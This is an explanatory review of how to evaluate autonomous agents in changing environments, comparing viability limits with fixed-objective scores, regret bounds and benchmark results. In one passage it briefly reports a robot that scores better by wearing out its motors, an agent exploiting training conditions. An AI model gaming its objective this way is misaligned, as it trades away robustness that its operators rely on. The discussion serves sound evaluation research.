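# Evaluating autonomous agents in changing environments: measures of viability and scores on a fixed objective

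## What is measured: agents, changing environments and two kinds of score

To evaluate an autonomous agent, evaluators run it in a real or simulated environment and record how it performs. They can score it in two broad ways. The usual practice in machine learning is to choose a goal beforehand and measure how much of it the agent achieves. The other way is to check whether the agent kept the quantities it depends on, such as energy, cash or error rate, within the limits it needs to keep operating. This idea began in physiology and reached engineering through cybernetics and control theory. The choice matters most in a non-stationary environment, where the rules, resources or rewards change while the agent is in it.

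### The agent and its run

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulation toolkit for changing environments, defines an agent as an entity that receives observations from an environment and takes actions that interact with it. One example is a small program that trades coffee, starting with a balance of $10,000, counting both cash and stock. Each morning it observes the price and its own holdings, then buys, sells or waits. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, such as "buy when the price is below last month's average, sell when it is above". The reward is a number the environment returns after each action, in this case the day's change in the balance after $40 of fixed costs.

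An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which the evaluator resets everything. The horizon is the length of time over which the evaluation runs. A common objective adds up the expected rewards over a horizon of H steps,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(H−1)R_H,

where γ is a weight that makes later rewards count for less. As *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, an objective of this kind leaves out everything after step H, which does little harm if later episodes resemble this one and a great deal if they don't. Suppose the trading rule nets $10 a day for 250 days, and then the market turns and the rule earns nothing, so that the fixed costs drain $40 a day. With γ set to 1, the rule scores a gain of $2,500 over 250 days and a loss of $7,500 over 500. The agent still has $2,500 at that point. If it needs $2,000 to keep its trading account open,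 it fails on day 513, and neither test runs long enough to catch it.

It also matters whether the market changes during a run or only between runs. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their record of past interactions while their parameters stay fixed. Testing an agent with fixed parameters is called a frozen evaluation, although the agent can still learn through what it keeps in memory. An agent that does well in a new market after a clean reset has shown that it generalises. It may still fail when the market changes during a run, because its memory then mixes evidence about the old and new markets, and it has to work out which is which.

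### Four questions about a change

Keplinger and colleagues write the environment's behaviour as a probability P(s′ | s, a, θ) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, where θ stands for the environment's parameters. In a non-stationary environment, θ changes over time as θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t). For the trader, θ might include the exchange's fee and price volatility. What the agent can observe, what its actions do and what counts as a reward can also change.

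Some changes happen whatever the agent does, as when a frost in Brazil raises the coffee price. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls this passive non-stationarity. In active non-stationarity, the change depends on the agent's own actions, as when its large orders push the price up. If other traders never change their policies, the agent can treat them as part of the environment, because their behaviour averages out into a stable market. Once they start learning, the same purchase in what looks like the same situation brings different results from one month to the next. An evaluator can replay one history of frosts to every agent under test, but cannot do this with changes that each agent partly causes.

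Changes in an environment also differ in tempo. A fee that climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 percent over 200 days moves by 0.002 points a day, and the mathematical literature models such drift by limiting the rate of change. The same rise overnight is a sudden change, and the usual model for such changes is a series of stable periods separated by breaks. Run and Ding add several other patterns, the most important being recurring change, such as an annual harvest season. An agent that copes well with one pattern can be bad at another, because they call for different kinds of memory. The agent should forget quickly after a sudden break, average over recent evidence under drift, and keep what it learned about conditions that may return.

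Tests differ in whether the agent is told that its environment has changed. Keplinger and colleagues use the example of Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the direction it intends only with a certain probability. When the ice gets more slippery, the agent may receive no notice, a signal that something has changed, or a signal that also gives the size of the change. For agents that plan ahead, the toolkit can also supply a model of the lake as it is now, but not of how it will change later. Run and Ding warn against treating results from these settings as interchangeable, because success after a clear announcement mostly shows that the agent can use announcements, whereas a hidden change also tests whether the agent notices it. They propose labelling every test with what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is. If an exchange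 swaps the codes for "buy" and "sell" overnight and sends a notice, the label is action/abrupt/explicit.

The last distinction, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight, is whether the evaluator could have listed the change in advance. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes that someone can list and assign probabilities to. If one $200 sack of coffee in fifty spoils, the trader doesn't know which sack it will be but can set aside $4 a sack and treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about outcomes that nobody can list or assign probabilities to in advance. The trader can't calculate how much to set aside for a kind of event that nobody has thought of.

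Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, used the distinction to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that a market could change constantly without upsetting anyone's plans if everyone knew the laws of the change. He also argued that a business doesn't need full foresight, because if it knows the probability of every possible outcome, it can pool many ventures and turn its losses into fixed costs.

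Not everyone accepts that the second category exists. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), which argues that machine learning neglects this category, cites Milton Friedman as the representative sceptic. Friedman held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The paper also quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that nobody could have stated the probability that the wheel would be invented, because describing the wheel would already have been inventing it. Friedman's position seems workable to methodologists for events that somebody can describe, but nobody could have described the wheel before its invention, so "conceivable" does not cover it.

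An evaluator who raises a fee without warning may surprise the agent and its developers, but the evaluator and anyone who has read the test's code know about the change in advance. The same is true of every shock that an evaluator writes into a test. A test can contain changes that surprise everybody only if it includes something outside the evaluator's control, such as a live market or rivals that learn.

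### Two kinds of score

A fixed-objective score measures how well an agent does on a goal and a test set chosen in advance, so it can rank agents by degree. Viability is a yes-or-no property. An agent is viable if all its critical quantities are within their limits, and no viable agent is more viable than another. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) defines this formally with a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each state the agent could be in. The states marked "true" make up the viability region. The region includes the limits themselves, so a trader whose limit is $2,000 is still viable with exactly that amount.

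Here are three imaginary coffee traders after 250 days. To stay within the limits, a trader must keep a balance of at least $2,000 at all times and send no more than 2 percent of its orders in error.

| Agent | Gain | Lowest balance | Orders in error | Rank by gain | Viable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $1,500 | 0.5% | 1 | No |
| B | $1,000 | $8,000 | 1.0% | 2 | Yes |
| C | $200 | $2,100 | 1.9% | 3 | Yes |

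Agent A has the best score but is the only one to fail on viability. B and C are equal on viability, though C came within $100 of the limit and B never went near it. A's result depends on whether the evaluator ends the run when its balance drops to $1,500. McShaffrey and Beer's models permanently remove an agent that crosses the boundary, because its equations have no meaning outside the region. Under that rule, A never reaches its $4,000. An evaluator interested only in the final gain would let the run continue, and A would recover.

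*Viability Evolution* (Mattiussi and Floreano, 2003), a technical report on evolutionary algorithms, gives the biological background to this contrast. These algorithms are programs that search for solutions by repeated variation and culling. The report starts from two cases in Darwin's account of the struggle for existence. In the first, two dogs struggle with each other for food when it is scarce, and which one lives depends on how they compare. In the second, a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, and it survives if it gets enough moisture, regardless of how it compares with its neighbours. The report calls the first kind of event selection and the second elimination.

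Selection and elimination both split a group into those kept and those removed, but they differ in what decides the split. An evaluator who keeps the best five of ten traders will have five afterwards, however good or bad they all are, while one who keeps every trader with at least $2,000 may have ten left, or none. Mattiussi and Floreano consider the objection that a laboratory could rank plants by measuring how little water each one needs. They agree that it could, but argue that survival in the field would not follow that ranking, because the water a plant gets depends on chance local conditions.

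Selection needs a function whose values have an order, usually the real numbers, while elimination needs only a set of acceptable values. Elimination therefore makes it easy to combine limits of different kinds. An engineer can require an amplifier's cost, gain and noise each to stay within a stated range without deciding how much extra noise to accept to save a dollar, and can add another requirement later without changing the others. To give the amplifier a single score, the engineer has to decide those trade-offs, but the score can then distinguish between two amplifiers that both meet the specification. An evaluator can also put a limit on the score itself. Floreano and Mattiussi's lecture slides, *Viability Evolution*, do this by making a minimum fitness part of the test for viability.

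### From physiology to the viability kernel

The same slides trace viability to three people: Walter Cannon, Ross Ashby and Jean-Pierre Aubin. Cannon, a physiologist, introduced the word homeostasis in the 1920s for the ways organisms keep their internal conditions fit for life. Textbooks often explain it with a thermostat, which pushes a variable back towards one fixed value. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) attributes that narrower reading to the cyberneticists and argues that Cannon's own conception was broad enough to include an organism that changes the value it maintains, as in a fever. In evaluation, distance from a fixed target would rank agents again, because it is a matter of degree, whereas a viability limit does not specify where inside the range an agent should be.

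In *Design for a Brain*, first published in 1952, the cyberneticist Ashby generalised this physiology and proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the organism's "essential variables" within physiological limits. One of his examples is blood glucose. The tissues starve if it falls below about 0.06 percent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 percent. Several mechanisms, from the release of adrenaline to appetite, counteract movement towards either limit. Ashby applied the same test to learned behaviour. A kitten may walk into a fire, but an experienced cat keeps its skin temperature within bounds by moving nearer as the fire sinks and further away as it flares.

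Ashby saw the awkward consequence and asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He answered that the question was not easy, and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that scores each possible course of events and looks for the best one. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, the mathematician Aubin (1982) objected that this presupposes a decision maker, information about the future and choices made once and for all at the start. Viability theory instead keeps every course of events that respects the constraints at each moment. A system well inside its limits can carry on as before. If it reaches the boundary and is heading outwards, it must find a different control or have the limits widened; otherwise it "dies".

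The central object in this theory is the viability kernel, which *Viability Kernel Approximation* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin) defines as the set of starting states from which at least one course of events never leaves the permitted set. It is often smaller than the permitted set. Suppose the coffee market lets the agent earn at most 0.5 percent a day on whatever it invests, with fixed costs still at $40 a day. With $8,000, the agent can earn just enough to cover its costs, so with that much or more it has some way of staying above $2,000 for ever. With $7,000 it has no way of doing so, although it is well within its limits. Even with everything invested, it loses $5 on the first day and slightly more on each day after that, and it drops below $2,000 on day 360. It would still have about $4,500 after 250 days, so a test of that length would record it as viable.

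The kernel depends on the environment, so a change in the environment can push an agent out of the kernel without any immediate loss to the agent. If the best daily return falls from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, the threshold rises from $8,000 to $10,000, and a trader holding $9,000 will eventually fail unless conditions improve. Being inside the kernel means only that some way of surviving exists, and a test of a particular agent measures whether that agent finds one. At the original 0.5 percent, a trader with $9,000 starts inside the kernel, but if it always invests half its balance, it loses $17.50 on the first day and eventually fails.

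### What it is that survives

So far, what survives or fails has been a single agent with its own account. It can also be a stored solution, such as a set of trading rules on file, which counts as failed when its results would fall outside the limits. Mattiussi and Floreano quote the biologist Richard Lewontin as saying that evolution's principles apply equally to genes, organisms, populations and species, and they add that a population at one level can act as an individual at the next. For example, if a trading firm has twenty rules on file and seventeen fail in a crash, the survivor count is three and the firm's population of rules is still alive.

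A population can therefore look far more robust than its members. If each of the twenty rules has a 20 percent chance of surviving a crash, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or almost 99 percent. If they share a weakness, so that all twenty survive or fail together, that chance is 20 percent.

The unit being evaluated can be a lineage, which consists of a solution and its modified descendants and can outlast every one of its members. Lehman and colleagues describe biological lineages as bets on future conditions, which survive or die out depending on what those conditions turn out to be. For the trading firm, a rule that fails in March may have a revised copy that is still trading in December. An evaluator would record this as a failure when tracking only the original rule, but as survival when tracking the lineage.

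## When a fixed-objective score misleads and when it is enough

A good score on a fixed objective is useful to an evaluator only as long as it predicts how the agent will do outside the test. Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, leave out unforeseen dangers, so an agent can raise its score by becoming more fragile. They support this with the mathematics of the field and with cases, many of them biological, but run no experiments.

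### How an agent can gain score and lose robustness

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the agent will work in the environment it trained in, or in others drawn from the same distribution. Researchers know this is unrealistic, so they may, for example, vary the friction in a simulator at random, or train an agent on thousands of tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. Lehman and colleagues answer that somebody still has to choose what varies and by how much. Training a car under a hundred levels of friction doesn't specifically prepare it for a new kind of vehicle on the road. Their own example is an agent that has learned from cap size and thickness which mushrooms are safe to eat. If an unknown species is close to edible ones in size and thickness, the agent's training favours eating it, though the sensible course is to leave it alone.

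The usual objective also discounts the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward or a disaster 50 periods from now counts for about half a percent of what it would count for today. Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step, but the theory behind them often assumes that the agent can recover from any state, which excludes the possibility of ruin.

Training usually resets everything after each episode. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its task slightly faster by wearing out its motors. Suppose working this way saves 2 percent of the time on each run and uses up 1 percent of the motors' life. This is better in training, where every run begins with new motors, but in a warehouse the robot would break down after 100 runs.

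A fixed-objective score is usually an average over outcomes, so it doesn't show how much they vary. Two taxis may both arrive after 40 minutes on average, one within 5 minutes either way and the other within 20, and that difference matters to a passenger with a train to catch. The average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If each of 1,000 self-driving cars has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the fleet loses one car a day on average, whether the cars fail independently or bad weather stops all of them on one day in 1,000.

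Under these assumptions, an agent can score higher by giving up its reserves. An airliner that carries just enough fuel for its route is lighter and cheaper to fly than one with fuel to spare, so it scores better on every flight that goes to plan. If the test includes no diverted flights, an optimiser that controls the fuel load will cut the reserve to nothing. This argument applies only when robustness lowers the score, because optimisation creates no pressure to remove a cautious habit that doesn't. Bowling and Elelimy object on related grounds to making an optimal policy the goal of an agent that has to keep learning.

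### A policy that wins over one period and loses over fifty

Policy A earns 10 in each period and runs a 5 percent risk of ruin, which ends the run. Policy B earns 6 with a 0.5 percent risk. Each receives its reward only if it survives the period, so over one period A expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and B expects 0.995 × 6 = 5.97. Over n periods, a policy that earns r and survives each period with probability s expects a total of

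r(s + s² + … + sⁿ) = rs(1 − sⁿ)/(1 − s).

| Periods | A survives | B survives | A's expected total | B's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% | 9.5 | 5.97 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 95.1% | 76 | 58 |
| 24 | 29.2% | 88.7% | 134.5 | 135.3 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 77.8% | 175 | 265 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 60.6% | 189 | 471 |

B overtakes A in period 24. Hardly any run of A earns close to its expected total of 175 over 50 periods. About one run in thirteen lasts all 50 periods and earns 500, while half end by period 14 with 130 or less.

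An evaluator who looks at 50 periods will therefore prefer B on expected reward, without a separate measure of survival. Preferring A was a mistake caused by too short a horizon. Discounting can cause the same mistake. If the run has no fixed end, the expected discounted total is rs/(1 − γs), and B leads only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.934. At 0.9, A leads by 65.5 to 57.1.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the risks, or at least that the test includes them. Suppose instead that ruin comes from something that happens only in deployment. Policy A then scores 500 over 50 test periods and policy B scores 300, and a longer test just widens the gap. Counting survivors wouldn't help either, because both policies survive every test run. Lehman and colleagues worry about this case, and changing the measure doesn't help unless the test conditions change too.

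### Anticipating dangers and filtering for survivors

Lehman and colleagues distinguish two ways of preparing for a changing world. In "anticipate-and-train", which they consider the dominant approach in machine learning, developers gather as many situations as they can, add others they imagine, train a single policy on all of them and deploy it. In "diversify-and-filter", a process keeps producing different candidates, and events remove the ones that fail. Evolution works this way, and markets and science largely do too.

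Policies A and B show how filtering can work without a forecast. Suppose there are 100 copies of each, nobody can tell them apart, and they fail independently. An agent picked at random has a 2.75 percent risk of ruin in the next period. After 50 periods, about 8 copies of A and 78 of B are left, so an agent picked from the survivors has a risk of about 0.9 percent. The average risk has fallen because most of the risky agents are gone, even though no individual agent has become safer. This is one way the Lindy effect can arise, the rule of thumb that something that has already lasted a long time is likely to last longer than something untested.

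Filtering is wasteful, since 114 of the 200 agents failed. It also protects only against dangers like those the survivors have already faced. In the paper's example, trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before better-adapted predators, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.

The biological evidence is also weak because it comes largely from species that survived. Lehman and colleagues emphasize the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread through waters it had never encountered. Organisms that made similar journeys and died out don't become examples. To estimate how robust evolved organisms are in general, a biologist would have to count those too.

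Most evolutionary algorithms search for the best solution in a fixed environment, and their populations soon converge on similar candidates, so the paper doesn't recommend them as they stand. One of its proposals is to train a diverse set of policies under ordinary conditions and then remove those that do poorly in unusual cases.

### Driving abroad and the ARC puzzles in 2026

Two of the paper's examples of what machines find hard need updating. People who learned to drive in the United States regularly manage on British roads, if uncomfortably. Lehman and colleagues thought it exceedingly ambitious to expect the same of a self-driving system trained only on American data. Robotaxis now operate in many American cities, according to *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026), and London's first service began on 3 September 2026. *Uber, Wayve launch London's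 first robotaxi service* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that it started with authorisation for 15 cars, each with a safety driver.

The London launch doesn't settle the question, because Wayve, the system's developer, is a British company. The human behind the wheel doesn't prove that the system is fragile either, because the cars' private-hire licences require a driver by law (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

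Results on the ARC puzzles have changed much more. François Chollet designed the puzzles to test whether a system can solve visual problems unlike any it has seen before. Lehman and colleagues noted that the puzzles had stymied language models until recently, and took this as a sign that models struggle with skills that have little support in their training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, has since risen from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

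The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games with no stated rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score of a frontier model was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports 81.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in December.

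The September and December figures come from a standard set-up in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With software that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump that OpenAI had already seen with an earlier model. A score on such a test therefore measures the model and its memory together, so changing either one means evaluating a different agent.

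Agents can also learn these games without any training on them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which each agent tries short sequences of actions and records the rules it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

These results are strong evidence that a model trained in the anticipate-and-train manner can pick up an unfamiliar task on the spot. They are weaker evidence about survival, because the official metric compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a human needs, so a wrong move only adds a few actions. An agent that crashes its car or loses its capital may learn just as much from the mistake, but it can't go on to use what it learned.

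### Objections to the argument

Models trained on very wide data already cope with many situations that their developers never listed. Lehman and colleagues accept this. They suggest that with enough data, much of language-based behaviour becomes interpolation between things the model has already seen, and that many routine situations need nothing more. They think the remaining failures, such as when users find new ways round a model's safeguards, reveal the neglect of Knightian uncertainty.

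This reply can be too easy to make, because after seeing the results anyone can attribute a success to coverage in the training data and a failure to novelty. To test the thesis, someone has to specify beforehand which tasks lie outside the training data. The ARC puzzles were an attempt to do that, and results on them since January 2025 have weakened the thesis.

Friedman's view of probability has a direct counterpart in machine learning, since a neural network will produce a probability for any input. Lehman and colleagues reply that the theory does not ensure that this probability is sensible when the input is far from the training data.

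*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defends the probabilistic view against them. A language model assigns some probability to every possible sequence of text, so even events that nobody has thought of get a share, either as rare events or as part of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything not yet seen. Statisticians can estimate the missing mass. If an operator has logged 1,000 faults and 12 of them were the only one of their kind, the standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. But the estimate assumes that the next fault comes from the same distribution as the last thousand, which may not be true in a changing environment. It also doesn't measure how much damage the new fault would do.

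An agent can choose between options without assigning a single probability to each outcome. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two options that pay out at random. The first pays with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both before every choice, so past results don't help predict the next one. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always takes the second option, even after a long stretch in which the first paid better. A formal method can therefore handle some of the uncertainty Knight described, but somebody still has to supply the two ranges, and they add no protection if an option can do something other than pay or not pay.

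Another objection, which is correct, is that survival is only another objective. An evaluator can give a reward of 1 for every period an agent stays alive, in which case A's expected total over 50 periods is 17.5 and B's is 44.1. Having an objective therefore isn't what makes agents fragile, but Lehman and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that claim. If developers train an agent to collect the survival reward in a fixed simulator, with discounting and regular resets, the agent can exploit those conditions just as it would with any other reward. In evolution, by contrast, real events remove organisms, and there is no final period. The choice between a survival reward and an income reward therefore matters less than the conditions under which the agent collects it.

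The hardest objection, which Lehman and colleagues raise themselves, is that it is unclear how anyone could measure an agent's robustness to events nobody can anticipate. An evaluator can partly address this by freezing an agent on 1 March and testing it in December on what happened in between, which nobody had to invent. The paper proposes something similar for training, in which competing language models learn from data in the order people produced it, so that later material filters the models.

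The result of such a test depends on what happens in the intervening months. If a serious upheaval comes once in ten years on average, there is a 93 percent chance that nine months will pass without one. The result is a record of past performance, which allows a fair comparison between agents that went through the same months but doesn't give the probability that any of them will survive the next surprise. An evaluator who doesn't want to wait has to design the shocks and hide them from the developers.

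### Choosing between the measures

A fixed-objective score is usually enough when failures are cheap to undo. If the operator can replace a ruined policy in time for the next period at a cost of c, policy A nets 9.5 − 0.05c per period on average and policy B nets 5.97 − 0.005c, however long the deployment. A is the better choice as long as a replacement costs less than about 78, or nearly eight periods of A's earnings. A program that sorts invoices is likely to fall below that threshold, since a clerk can correct its errors and reinstall it within the hour. The firm can learn most of what it needs to know about such a program from its average accuracy on a representative set of invoices. If ruin destroys something that no one can replace, the evaluator should measure survival directly.

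The length of the deployment matters when failures are permanent. If failed agents aren't replaced, A is the better choice for a job of 23 periods and B for one of 24 or more. An evaluator who can't run a test that long can estimate the risk per period from shorter runs and extrapolate with the formula above, if there is good reason to expect the risk to stay constant. That assumption is often unjustified in a changing environment, and the evaluator then needs longer runs, or runs that include changes, to find out how the agents do.

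Such a calculation is reliable only if the evaluator knows enough about the likely changes. Suppose B's expected total is still 265 over 50 periods, but A's risk of ruin is uncertain. A's expected total is 312 if the risk is 2 percent and 209 if it is 4 percent, and the two agents break even at about 2.8 percent. A company may have enough records of worn bearings or late deliveries to tell 2 percent from 4, but it has no records of a kind of change that has never happened. In that case the ranking by expected reward rests on a guess, and it is more informative to test which agents stay within their limits under varied conditions that their developers didn't prepare them for.

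These considerations can favour different measures for the same agent. A delivery company can replace one broken robot cheaply, which favours an average score. But if all its robots run the same policy, one unfamiliar situation may stop the whole fleet on the same day. The company then has to pay for a new policy, so the price of a single robot is the wrong value of c.

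## Scoring performance while the target moves

When an environment changes, the best possible result usually changes too. A trader who makes $6 a day is doing badly in a month when $10 a day is possible, but well in a month when the most possible is $7. Researchers who study sequential decisions and optimisation therefore compare an agent's performance at each moment with the best possible at that moment. This is the strongest form of performance scoring, and it is fairer to compare viability with this than with a plain average.

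### Regret against a moving best choice

Much of this work uses the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Suppose the coffee trader sells one sack a day for 100 days, choosing one of four markets each day, and a new tariff takes effect after day 50.

| Market | Profit per sack, days 1–50 | Profit per sack, days 51–100 | Total if used every day |
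|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $2 | $600 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | $600 |
| 3 | $7 | $1 | $400 |
| 4 | $5 | $6 | $550 |

Regret is the shortfall against some standard of comparison. Static regret uses the single option that would have earned most over the whole run, which here is market 1 or market 2, at $600. Dynamic regret uses the best option at each moment:

dynamic regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where r*ₜ is the highest expected reward available at step t and rₜ is the expected reward of the agent's choice. The best sequence is market 1 up to day 50 and market 2 afterwards, for a total of $900.

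A trader who stays at market 1 earns $600, so it has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of $300. Moving to market 2 on day 51 earns $900, which gives a static regret of −$300 and a dynamic regret of zero. A low static regret is therefore weak evidence that an agent has adapted. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) puts the two standards on one scale by limiting how often the comparison may switch options. In this example, allowing one switch raises the comparison's earnings from $600 to $900.

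### What limits the regret

An agent that doesn't know what is coming will lose some reward while it finds out what has changed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how small that loss can be. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and cap the total variation at a budget V. The total variation is the largest change in any arm's expected reward at each step, summed over the run. If $10 counts as 1, the tariff adds 0.8 to this total, because market 1 falls by $8.

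With K arms and T steps, every policy has a regret of at least the order of

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

in some environment within the budget. Besbes and colleagues also give a policy that achieves this order, up to a factor logarithmic in K.

The exponents come from a construction that divides the run into batches of Δ steps. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm gives a reward with probability ½ + ε, and the others give one with probability ½. An agent needs about 1/ε² trials to tell this difference from chance, so if ε is about 1/√Δ, the batch ends before the agent can reliably find the better arm. The agent loses about εΔ = √Δ in each batch, or T/√Δ over the run. The changes between batches use up about εT/Δ = T/Δ^(3/2) of variation, so a budget of V allows batches as short as about (T/V)^(2/3) steps. Substituting that length into T/√Δ gives a loss of about V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

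Dividing the bound by T gives a regret per step of order (KV/T)^(1/3), which for a fixed number of arms depends only on V/T, the average speed of change. Without the constant, the bound is 0.2 per step for two arms with a budget of 4 over 1,000 steps. Spreading the same variation over 8,000 steps lowers it to 0.1, so change has to be eight times slower to halve the bound. If the budget grows in proportion to the run, reaching 32 over 8,000 steps, the bound stays at 0.2 per step however long the run lasts. This is a worst case, and an agent may do much better in a particular environment. The bound is also the same for slow drift and a sudden break that use up the same budget.

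The variation budget can overstate the difficulty. If all four markets rise and fall together with the world price, the variation is large but the best market stays the same. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) instead counts how many times the best arm changes. For S changes, its method has regret close to the order of √(KT(S+1)) and does not require S in advance.

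Even without noise in the rewards, keeping up with change means losing some reward. One sale at a market then reveals its price exactly, but a market the trader isn't using can improve unnoticed until the trader sells a sack there. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that for A arms and a variation budget B of at most 1, the best achievable worst-case regret without noise is of order A + B√(AT), up to a maximum of T. For four markets, 10,000 days and a budget of 0.5, that is about 104, where the best possible day counts as 1, again leaving out constants.

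This result assumes that the agent knows the budget. Zhang also shows that a single policy designed to do well at every budget can do worse by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), or about 7 with these numbers. An evaluator who tells agents how much change to expect is therefore giving them valuable information, and should report having done so.

Even the best possible agent can have a large dynamic regret. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) describes a bandit whose first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. The second arm gives either 0 or 1, depending on a fair coin toss before every step. Someone who could see the coin would average 0.9. An agent that can't see it does best by taking the first arm every time, which gives a dynamic regret of 100 over 1,000 steps. But the second arm can also be described as giving 1 with a constant probability of ½.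 Under that description nothing changes, the best choice averages 0.8, and the same agent with the same experience has no regret. To avoid penalizing agents for what nobody could predict, an evaluator can also run an agent that knows the rules of change but can't see the draws, and report its regret next to the others.

### Moving peaks and offline error

In evolutionary dynamic optimisation, a program searches for the best solution to a problem that changes during the search. The usual test is the moving peaks benchmark, a landscape of hills that shift. *A Simple Yet Effective Approach to Robust Optimization Over Time* (2019) defines the value of a candidate solution x as

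f(x) = maxₘ (hₘ − wₘ‖x − cₘ‖),

where peak m has height hₘ, steepness wₘ and centre cₘ, all of which move at random when the environment changes. *Tracking Extrema in Dynamic Environment using Multi-Swarm Cellular PSO with Local Search* (2013) lists common settings: ten peaks in five dimensions, heights between 30 and 70, and a change every 5,000 evaluations, where an evaluation means computing the value of one candidate.

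In a simple example, a one-dimensional landscape has two peaks. Peak A is at 10, with height 50 and steepness 2, and peak B is at 30, with height 40 and steepness 1. After a program has found the optimum at 10, A sinks to 44 and moves to 11, while B rises to 47. The old solution is now worth 42, 5 below the new optimum. Program P searches only around A, so it climbs to 44 and stays 3 short. Program Q discards everything it has found and searches the whole landscape again. In this example, P's error is 5 for the first 500 evaluations and 3 after that, while Q's is 20 for the first 1,000 evaluations and 0 after that.

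Offline error is the gap between the optimum and the best solution found since the last change, averaged over all evaluations. Best error before change counts only the gap at the end of each period between changes. With a change every 5,000 evaluations, P has the lower offline error, 3.2 against 4.0, but Q has the lower error just before the next change, 0 against 3. If changes came every 10,000 evaluations, Q would have the lower error on both measures, with an offline error of 2.0 against 3.1. Offline error suits a solution that is in use while the search continues, such as the settings of a running plant, while best error before change suits a user who waits for the search to finish and acts once.

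*A Data-Driven Evolutionary Transfer Optimization for Expensive Problems in Dynamic Environments* (2022) uses both measures. Readers have to check the formula, though, because *A Diverse Clustering Particle Swarm Optimizer for Dynamic Environment* (2020) uses "offline error" to mean the average of one error per environment. Offline error remains a common target. *Detect and Act* (2026) tries to minimise it because it captures both convergence speed and recovery after a change. It does capture both, but P and Q show that readers cannot work out each one from the total.

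Many algorithms for these problems keep several groups of candidates, each on its own peak. A program with a group already on B would have had the new optimum at once. Some algorithms also receive a signal when the landscape changes. *A Perturbation and Speciation-Based Algorithm for Dynamic Optimization Uninformed of Change* (Signorelli and Yaman, 2025) presents an algorithm that gets no signal and compares it separately with informed algorithms, which get one, and with other uninformed algorithms. It beat the uninformed ones in all scenarios and was competitive with the informed ones. A single ranking would not have shown how much of an algorithm's lead came from the signal.

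Offline error resembles dynamic regret per step, except that it counts only the best solution found so far, so trying a terrible one doesn't worsen a program's score. That is reasonable when candidates exist only in a simulator. But the trader loses a sack of coffee with each bad experiment, and dynamic regret includes that loss.

Some measures score only the recovery after a change. The absolute recovery rate, defined in *Neural Networks in Evolutionary Dynamic Constrained Optimization* (2020), is the average improvement since the change divided by the gap just after it. P scores 0.36 and Q scores 0.8, partly because Q fell further and had more to regain. The same paper ignores solutions that break a constraint, and if a generation contains no permitted solution, it records the worst value that a permitted one could have. A breach of the limits therefore enters the average as a bad score,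 which a reader can't distinguish from an ordinary bad stretch.

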